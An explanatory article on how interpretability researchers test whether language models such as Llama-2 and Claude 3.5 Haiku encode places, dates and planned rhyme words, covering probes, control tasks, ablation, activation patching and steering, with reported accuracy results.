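# How language models encode place, time and planned words: the interpretability evidence

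## What does it mean for a language model to hold a place, a date or a future word?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

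Language models are trained on text full of geography, history and verse, but they are not explicitly trained to form a map, keep a calendar or choose a rhyme in advance. Researchers have found what look like all three inside them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered the latitudes and longitudes of places, and the dates of people and events, from the internal numbers of Meta's Llama-2 models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a representation of the word "rabbit" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, before the model began the line that ends in that word. Both results come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. How much they establish depends on how the network works.

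### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and later interpretability work builds on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The list has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and the value of that stream at a given layer is called an activation.

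A layer does its adding in two steps, attention and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream with the attention output already in it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which changes little for present purposes.

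Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors from each position's stream, called the query, key and value. It scores how well one position's query matches another position's key by taking their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream of the position the query came from.

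The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, usually about four times the length of the vector. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts. Some newer models replace the single MLP with several "experts" and use a router to pick a few for each token. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that this changes little here, since every expert takes its input from the same residual stream and adds its output back to it.

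After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the current position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what is already there. They also stressed that the stream at one position often carries information about other tokens. A line break has almost no meaning of its own, so the stream at its position has plenty of room for other information.

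### Features as directions

Looking for a single neuron that represents "this is a city" mostly fails, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries of the activation. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, usually as such a direction. Its strength is the dot product of the direction with the activation.

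Suppose a stream has only two entries and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "city". The activation (2, 1) then gives a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The activation (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, even though its entries are larger in magnitude. If an experimenter adds three times the direction to the second activation, the reading rises from 0 to 3, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction doesn't change. Experimenters can therefore use the same direction to measure a property and to change it, which makes experiments on features practical.

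A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They call the broader idea that concepts correspond to directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis, a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some known representations aren't linear. They also define "feature" more strictly than many papers do. To count as a feature, a direction has to predict a property, and changing the direction has to change the behaviour that goes with that property.

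Latitude is a harder test than "city" of the idea that features are directions. "City" is a yes-or-no property, but latitude is a quantity, so the reading along a direction that represents it must increase steadily from south to north. When Gurnee and Tegmark wrote, almost all the evidence for features as directions concerned yes-or-no properties or categories.

### What a later word can read

In these models, an attention head at position *i* can read position *j* only where *j* ≤ *i*, in the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), so it cannot read later positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as standard and used in the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

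The activations at a given token therefore cannot depend on anything that follows it, and are the same whether the text goes on to earthquakes or to film studios. Every later position can use them, but only in later layers. Attention in layer 31 uses what earlier positions held after layer 30, so a representation that forms in a late layer at one position can affect only even later layers at the positions after it. This is why researchers who look for a stored word report both a token position and a layer.

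Since the network can't return to a token and reprocess it, training favours activations that will be useful for whatever comes next. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, could recover a newspaper headline's publication date better from a full stop placed after the headline than from its last word. They took this as a sign that full stops hold some summary of the sentence before them. Similarly, a line break in a poem comes after all of the first line and before all of the second, so anything the model stores there is available to every word of the second line.

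The model may not need the information available at the line break, because the last word of the first line is available too. It could ignore the line break, write most of the second line without planning how it ends, and attend back to that last word only when it is time to rhyme. The finished couplet might look the same whether or not the model planned the rhyme.

### A city and a carrot

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled a world dataset of 39,585 names, including "Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica". They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at its last token, once for every layer. The last token is the sensible place to look because each token's stream can reflect only the text up to that point, and at "Los" the name could still become Los Alamos. A probe, a small model fitted to predict coordinates, computes a latitude and a longitude from the saved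 vector with one dot product each. For Los Angeles, the correct values are about 34 degrees north and 118 degrees west. The procedure for dates is the same, except that the target is a year, such as the year of death for "Cleopatra".

In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team found features for "rabbit" already active on the line break, six words before the word itself. They had expected the model to improvise, with the rhyme and the sense of the line combining to favour "rabbit" only at the last moment.

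### Decodable, used, used as a map or a plan

The weakest thing one can say about either example is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) puts the usual inference in one sentence: if the probe performs well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. The underlying notion is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, writes as

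$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here *H* measures uncertainty. If *X* is the latitude and *Y* is the activation, the result is above zero whenever knowing the activation narrows down the latitude at all.

Carrying information about a place, a date or a future word is a low bar, because a model can carry information it doesn't use. Yetman, a philosopher, compares this to a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink the printer had in stock as well as the streets, though people only use the street information to navigate. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make the same point about future words in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A probe could probably predict far in advance the tokens of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model does no planning. Gurnee and Tegmark, who use probes themselves, also caution that a probe's accurate predictions don't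 show that the model uses the information the probe found.

The model uses the information when later computation depends on it in a way that fits its content. Someone who mops up spilled milk with Yetman's map is using the map, but not as a source about streets. To test for this kind of use in a network, experimenters change the activation and see whether the output changes to match. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such a test on a model that plays the board game Othello. When experimenters altered the activity pattern that corresponded to a black tile on square e4, the model's moves became more appropriate to a white tile there.

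Information can pass the first test but fail this one. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that several families of open models carry information at the line break that could be used to plan a rhyme, but take the rhyme from the last word of the previous line. Of the models it compares, only Google's Gemma-3-27B came to depend on the line break. Someone who had only trained probes at the line break would have concluded that all of the models plan the rhyme.

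The strongest claim is that the model uses the information as a coordinate or as a plan. Suppose a model has a separate feature for membership of each country but doesn't represent where countries lie. Gurnee and Tegmark explain that a probe could still output latitudes by multiplying each country's feature by that country's latitude and adding up the results. It would put every French town at the centre of France. The model might well use its France feature, for instance to predict that the next words will be French, so the information would be both decodable and used. But the geometry would come from the probe, which learned it from the labels. For the model to have a coordinate, its own computation would have to use the distances and directions between places.

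For plans, the matching distinction is between forward and backward planning. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as forming a representation, at an earlier position, of properties of a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital, so the representation affects the later word without affecting the word before it. For the couplet to show both kinds of planning, the representation at the line break must influence both "rabbit" and the words that lead to it, such as "like", which sets up a comparison.

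Philosophers disagree about what an internal state must do to count as a representation. Harding proposed in 2023 that it must carry information about a property, that the system must use the information for a given task, and that the state must be capable of being wrong. Yetman accepts most of this but objects to judging a state by one task, because a map of Toronto should explain trips between any two points in the city. Similarly, a latitude that influenced only one kind of sentence would be a very limited map. He also drops the requirement about error. A map with correct highways and wrong side streets still works for a driver who stays on the highways, so success doesn't require complete accuracy. Errors can still be useful evidence, though. If the activation for a town encodes the wrong latitude and the model's answers are wrong in the same direction, it is harder to argue that the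 model doesn't use that latitude.

To claim that a model holds a map or a plan is to claim that it represents information the visible text does not state. That information may be a fact about the world, such as the latitude of Los Angeles, or a word the model has not yet written, such as the "rabbit" that follows the carrot line. In both cases, researchers can mistakenly credit the model with structure that came from elsewhere. An apparent map may come from the probe's labels, and an apparent plan may only reflect how predictable the text is. To rule this out, researchers have to change the stored information and check whether the model's output changes as it would if the model were using a coordinate or a plan.

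## How do researchers tell what a model encodes from what it uses?

Researchers usually start by testing what a probe can decode, because fitting one requires no change to the model. They then intervene at the layers and positions where the probe did well.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose the property is the year a historical figure died, and the experimenter has saved each name's last-token activation at one layer. With *n* names and *d* numbers per activation, the activations form a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. The years go into a second table, *Y*. A linear probe is a list of weights *W*, one for each column of *A*. Its prediction for a name is the dot product of *W* with that name's activation.

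Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^T A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^T Y$$

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which the experimenter sets. The expression on the right gives the best weights directly (*I* is the identity matrix).

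An invented example with a single weight shows what the penalty does. Three people have activations of −1, 0 and 1, and their years of death, centred on the average, are −100, 0 and 100. *AᵀY* is (−1)(−100) + 0 + (1)(100) = 200, and *AᵀA* is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the weight is 200/(2 + λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), the weight is 100 and all three predictions are exact. With a penalty of λ = 2, the weight is 50 and the predictions shrink to −50, 0 and 50.

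The penalty would be unnecessary with one weight and perfect data. But a probe on a Llama-2 model has thousands of weights for each quantity it predicts, and it can combine large positive and negative weights to match chance patterns in the training names. The penalty discourages such combinations. Gurnee and Tegmark set λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which is equivalent to fitting the probe to all the training names but one, checking its prediction for the missing name, repeating this for every name and keeping the λ with the smallest errors.

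The experimenter then tests the probe on names that were not in its training set. The test is fair only if the probe can't get the answers from related names in the training set. If one of a singer's songs is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can use the singer to date the second song. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all of a creator's works in the same set, and did the same for buildings in one New York complex, such as LaGuardia airport. They also rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of the state.

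### Three ways to score the predictions

The most common score is R squared, which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here *yᵢ* is the true value for item *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does only as well as predicting the average every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the example with a penalty of 2, the squared errors add up to 5,000 and the squared distances from the average to 20,000, so R squared is 0.75.

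Spearman rank correlation measures how well the ranking of items by predicted value agrees with their ranking by true value, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order. It ignores the size of the errors. The shrunken predictions −50, 0 and 50 are in the right order, so their Spearman correlation is 1 even though two of the three dates are off by 50 years.

Gurnee and Tegmark added a third score because an error of 500 kilometres is much more serious for a city on the American East Coast than for one in Siberia. An item's proximity error is the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to that item's true position than its own predicted position is. If a probe puts Boston out at sea, and 40 of 1,000 other places have predicted positions nearer to the real Boston, Boston's proximity error is 0.04. Lower is better, and random predictions average 0.5.

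### When the probe has memorised the answers

Testing a probe on new items can show that it has only memorised its training data, but in studies of grammar the test items often aren't new, because the same words recur across texts. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can become by memorising words. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

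For comparison they built a control task. They drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and gave the word that label wherever it appeared, so "cat" might be number 12 in every sentence. No rule about language connects the words with these labels. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering what it drew. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

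$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network with one layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. With 10 neurons, the network still labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

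Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that the probe was exploiting this. They also kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the trained layers above them with untrained ones. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, so an accuracy in the high nineties doesn't show that the trained layers contributed much.

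*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for ignoring context. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same label every time. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table, which makes it an odd standard for judging a task where context matters. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Yonatan Belinkov, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences.

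Place names don't fit the original control-task design either, because they hardly ever recur in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. A probe that had memorised random coordinates for the training names couldn't use them to predict coordinates for the test names. Testing on held-out names therefore provides much of the same check as a control task, but it doesn't stop a probe from memorising information that many names share, such as each country's position.

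Some researchers build probes without fitting thousands of weights. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes the average activation over one group of prompts, subtracts the average over a contrasting group and uses the difference as the probe's direction. The paper still runs two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with random directions. The two controls' scores differ more in spread than in average, so a direction that beats the average control by a few points may stand out from one control's scores but fall well within the range of the other's.

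### When the model ignores what the probe finds

A probe can also pass every test of memorisation and still pick up information that plays no part in the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data where a chosen property was useless. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision.

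They then fitted probes to tell past from present on other sentences, where a guess would be right half the time. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which came from earlier training on general text. When the networks started with random word vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance and still almost the same whether or not tense could help.

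In an artificial version of the task, the networks compared strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and only the first letter of each string mattered. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. Probes detected whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The effect was weaker in networks with smaller representations, perhaps because they had less room for unneeded detail.

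These were small networks trained for a single task. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, and latitude is bound to help with some of it, so these results are weak evidence that Llama-2 never uses the latitudes a probe finds. But the probe doesn't show that latitude contributed to any particular answer.

Belinkov attributes the problem to training the probe separately from the model. Once the activations are saved, the procedure no longer involves the model's own predictions. Some researchers have therefore used probes to edit the activations and checked how the model's predictions change. In one such experiment that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations so that a probe could read a subject's grammatical number more easily, and the model then got better at choosing matching verbs. In another, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts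 of speech and found that removing an easily decoded property sometimes did little harm to the model's predictions. These results indicate that the model's predictions depend on only some of the properties a probe can decode.

### Ablation

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the experimenter sets a neuron, an attention head or a feature to zero while the model runs, then checks how the output changes. If the model gets worse at something, later computation depended on that component.

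Even if ablating a component spoils a model's answer, the component may not have carried the information of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it is about the Colosseum and that it states a fact about a location. Ablating a component that handles any of these can spoil the answer.

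A neuron's neutral value may not be zero. Suppose a neuron stays close to 5 on nearly all text and rises to 6 for places in Europe. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they almost never received in training, and the resulting errors may have nothing to do with Europe. Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its average, which removes the difference between European and other places while keeping the value ordinary. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled. However, replacing many values with their averages at once can still create a combination that no real text produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also lists resample ablation, which replaces the value with one from the model's run on a different input.

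### Activation patching

The replacement can test for one particular piece of information if the experimenter chooses that other input carefully. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard experiment as two prompts and three runs. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and token position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the other answer, even though everything outside the patch came from the Colosseum prompt. The experimenter repeats the third run at other layers and positions to find where the patch changes the answer.

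The patch can locate only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would locate the language of the text. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the choice of which fact to recall.

Researchers also patch activations in two directions. Denoising copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, to see whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the activation is sufficient to restore it. Noising copies in the opposite direction, to see whether the behaviour breaks. If it does, the original activation was necessary. An activation can pass either test and fail the other.

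Their invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows why. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising the head prevents the correct answer. But if the experimenter inserts the head's output into a run on two random words, the output doesn't change, because "Peace" is still missing. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else. That would be wrong in this circuit, because the head is necessary but its output isn't enough by itself.

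Parallel routes cause the opposite error. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until the heads that normally perform a task fail. Noising the main head then makes it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% was visible. *Where's the Plan?* reports a related problem in Gemma-3-27B, where patching attention heads one at a time at the line break had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but patching five of them together did.

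A patch can also carry information the experimenter didn't mean to test, because copying the residual stream at a position copies everything the model has stored there. *Where's the Plan?* patches between first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". If a patch at the line break makes the second line rhyme with "fear", the patch may have supplied either a rhyme the model had already chosen, such as "appear", or the word "fear" itself, leaving the model to find a rhyme later.

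The paper's controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any disturbance would have changed the rhyme. In tests on one pair of prompts, copying the activation at the last word of the first line from one prompt into the other produced the new rhyme in up to 96% of completions for Gemma-3-27B and 90% for Qwen3-32B. Replacing that activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced it.

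The choice of score can also mislead researchers. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it computes probabilities. For the Colosseum, this is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The logit difference registers partial effects that are too small to change the top answer, and it doesn't react more strongly near a threshold, as probability does. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a denoising patch that only damages the model usually improves the logit difference too, because it lowers the wrong answer's logit, which started high. Researchers can detect this by looking at the two logits separately.

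### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component that receives the altered activation, so the experimenter learns that the information matters but not how it reaches the output. Path patching restricts the change to one chosen route.

*Where's the Plan?* does this in two stages to test whether particular attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. First, the experimenter runs the model on the "fright" line, but replaces the residual stream at "fright" with the one from the "fear" line, and records what the chosen heads write at the line break. Then the experimenter runs the model on the untouched "fright" line and substitutes only those recorded outputs. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the influence must have passed from the last word through those heads to the line break, and from there to the output.

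Path patching distinguishes two cases that, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, look identical under ordinary patching. In one, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the other, it affects the output directly, and the second component only strengthens or weakens that effect. Path patching still has the same difficulties with backup routes and the choice of prompts, and it tests only the routes researchers think to try, out of an enormous number in a large model.

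### Steering with a difference of means

Steering adds a vector to the activation and leaves the rest of it in place. The usual vector is a difference between two averages. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", the experimenter collects lines of verse of both kinds and averages the activations at the same position and layer for each kind. Then

$$v_{s \to t} = \bar h_t - \bar h_s, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{s \to t}$$

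where $\bar h_s$ is the average for the original rhyme, $\bar h_t$ the average for the target rhyme, *h* the activation on a new line and α the strength of the push. Maar and colleagues used 85 lines for each rhyme family and added the vector at a single token.

Averaging over many lines removes much of the unwanted context that a single patch carries. One line that rhymes with "pain" may be about weather and another about a train, but these differences largely cancel out. They don't cancel if the two groups of lines differ consistently in something besides the rhyme, such as when the "-ain" lines are gloomier. Steering also takes more data than patching. *Where's the Plan?* used 1,000 runs to compute its steering vectors and five pairs of prompts for its patching experiments.

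Both papers set α to 1.5. Maar and colleagues say that a strength of 1 often works, but that somewhat larger values have a more consistent effect and compensate for errors in estimating the vector. Larger values also make the activation less natural. If the original rhyme averages 2 along some direction and the target rhyme averages 4, a typical line ends up at 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5, beyond the average for lines that have the target rhyme. Researchers can apply the same vector to whole activations or to single features, including features extracted with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers.

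When steering works, later layers must respond to the direction added at that position. Maar and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, arguing that if changing an early position predictably alters a later word, the early position must have held a representation of that word. But *Where's the Plan?* points out that information at the line break might influence the output only when an experimenter inserts it. A model that normally finds its rhyme by attending to the last word of the first line could still follow a strong rhyme signal added at the line break.

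To test whether the model uses the information it stores at the line break, an experimenter would have to remove that information, leave the last word intact and see whether the rhyme fails. A failure would be good evidence that the model had been relying on the line break, as long as the edit didn't damage anything else. If the model still rhymed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could have switched to the last word as a backup.

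## How accurately can places and dates be read from a model's activations?

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets, three of places and three of dates, and fitted a separate probe for every combination of dataset, model and layer. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six models from Pythia, an open research family, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each probe's input was the activation at the last token of a name or headline.

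The table gives R squared for linear probes on names outside the training set, at a layer 60% of the way through the model.

| Dataset | Items | Source | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | DBpedia and census data | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | The city's list of points of interest | 0.219 | 0.359 |
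| Historical figures, by year of death (1000 BC to AD 2000) | 37,539 | A public dataset of notable people | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date (1950 to 2020) | 31,321 | DBpedia | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by publication date (2010 to 2020) | 28,389 | A collection of the paper's headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

An R squared of 0.911 means that the squared errors add up to about 9% of what they would be if every guess were the average position. The square root of 9% is 30%, so a typical error is about 30% of a typical place's distance from that average. For the headlines, the same calculation gives about 50%, which would be about a year and a half if the headlines were spread evenly over ten years.

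The rows aren't directly comparable, because each score measures errors against the spread of its own dataset. An error too small to notice on a world map could put a New York school outside the city. In kilometres, the New York probe may well be the most accurate of the three place probes, since even always guessing the middle of the city is never very far off. Its low score means the activations add little to that guess.

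Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to be the hardest dataset because most of its entries are obscure. They include schools, churches, public housing and bridges such as the Borden Avenue Bridge, which may have appeared only a few times in a model's training data. The largest model also had its biggest relative advantage on New York. The score rose only from 0.219 to 0.237 between the 7b and 13b models, then to 0.359 for the 70b model. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

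### Layers, model size and the type of probe

On all six datasets, the scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. This fits earlier research on factual recall, which found that MLPs in the early and middle layers supply information about a subject, usually at the last token of its name. The plateau is less informative than the rise because information stays in the residual stream by default, so a probe can still find latitude in the second half of the model even if no layer there uses it.

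Larger models did better, but size isn't the only factor. The Pythia models scored much lower than the Llama-2 models, even though the largest Pythia model is about as big as Llama-2-7b. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. But the two families also trained on different collections of text, so the comparison can't show whether the amount of text explains the gap.

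They then replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 neurons, which could have found coordinates stored nonlinearly. It never improved R squared by more than about 0.02. With Llama-2-70b, the score rose from 0.911 to 0.926 on the world dataset and fell from 0.359 to 0.312 on New York, probably because the network overfitted. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable. They separately tested whether the linear probe had found a map or assembled one from separate facts about countries, by holding out whole countries.

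### Asking the model first

In these experiments, the model was given only a name. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether asking for a location would improve the scores, by putting a question in front of the name, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of Los Angeles". The question made little or no difference. The same was true of a hint that the place was in the United States or New York, which they added to help with common names such as City Hall. This is not very surprising, because training already favours activations that suit whatever text might follow a name.

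Putting ten random tokens in front of the name, however, lowered the scores for Llama-2-70b by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, though by less. Capitals break a name into unusual tokens, which probably makes it harder for the early layers to reassemble it. A score for bare names may be a poor guide to how well the same information can be recovered in the middle of a long document, although ordinary prose differs from random tokens.

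Probing headlines at an added full stop was the one change that clearly helped. Headlines contain more clues to their dates than entries in the other datasets do. For example, anyone who remembers the pandemic could date "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" to about 2020. The model can use the same clues without having stored a date for the article, and by the full stop it has read them all. Entries in the entertainment dataset also contain a clue, the creator's name. In "Stephen King's It", the name narrows down the date even if the model has never come across the book.

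### Which places and people are in the data

The score of 0.911 is for fairly well-known places. Gurnee and Tegmark kept a place in the world dataset only if its English Wikipedia page had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough test of whether a language model should know about it. They acknowledge that this skews the data towards the English-speaking world. They also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country. A probe could score better by shifting its predictions for anything that looks like a station towards Britain.

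For historical figures, they took the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, using a person's Wikidata entry number as an admittedly imperfect measure of fame. For headlines, they tried to keep only reports of datable events by dropping questions, articles after the first ten pages of the print edition, and articles from outside five news desks. These choices are sensible for testing whether a model encodes dates at all, but they make the scores higher than they would be for a random person or article.

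### Smaller and older models

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) reached a much more modest conclusion in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, two years before the Llama-2 results. They probed for the positions of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They placed each city in short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged its activations over the last four layers. For comparison, they used Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

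With a linear probe, the average error was 3,077 kilometres for the larger BERT, the best of the models, and 4,498 for GPT-2, the worst. As a control, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities and fitted the probe again, which gave errors of about 6,900 kilometres. They summarised the comparison as

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

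For the larger BERT this is 1 − 3,077/6,911, or about 0.55, so the probe clearly recovered some geographic information. But an error of 3,000 kilometres only places a city on roughly the right continent. Word2Vec, with an error of 3,447 kilometres, did better than every model except the larger BERT, and with a nonlinear probe it did better than all of them. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, though the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

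Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the modest result to model size, since the largest of those models had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as Llama-2-70b. Later evidence suggests size is only part of the explanation. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran 39,504 names from the world dataset through eleven model families, including GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, Pythia and Llama-2. They found recognisable world maps even in tiny models. The larger BERT, which Liétard and colleagues had also probed, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size.

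Some of the difference between Liétard and colleagues' results and Godey and colleagues' probably comes from the probes. Liétard and colleagues used about 2,800 cities to fit up to 1,024 weights per coordinate, and did little to tune the penalty on those weights. Godey and colleagues trained on more than ten times as many names. Results also look worse when reported as errors in kilometres than as R squared, which can be high even when a probe gets little more than the continent right.

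In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter review of the Llama-2 results, Ruder found them unsurprising given this earlier work. Researchers had long known that subtracting the Word2Vec vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding "Italy" gives a vector close to "Rome". Ruder argued that researchers need to compare recent models with older ones on the same tasks to find out whether the recent ones encode more about space. This is a fair criticism of the scores in the table, because without a Word2Vec score for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 0.911 requires a large language model.

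### Better on average, less even across countries

Godey and colleagues made part of that comparison. Their main result, that R squared rose consistently with model size whatever the architecture, supports Gurnee and Tegmark. Although their training text presumably covered more of the world, the multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT scored below similar models trained mostly on English.

Larger models also have longer activations, so their probes have more weights, and this alone might raise the scores. To check, Godey and colleagues doubled the length of each activation by joining it to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. This is a weak test, because a linear probe can't do anything with two copies of a number that it couldn't do with one. Shortening the larger models' activations to the length of the smaller models' activations would have been more convincing.

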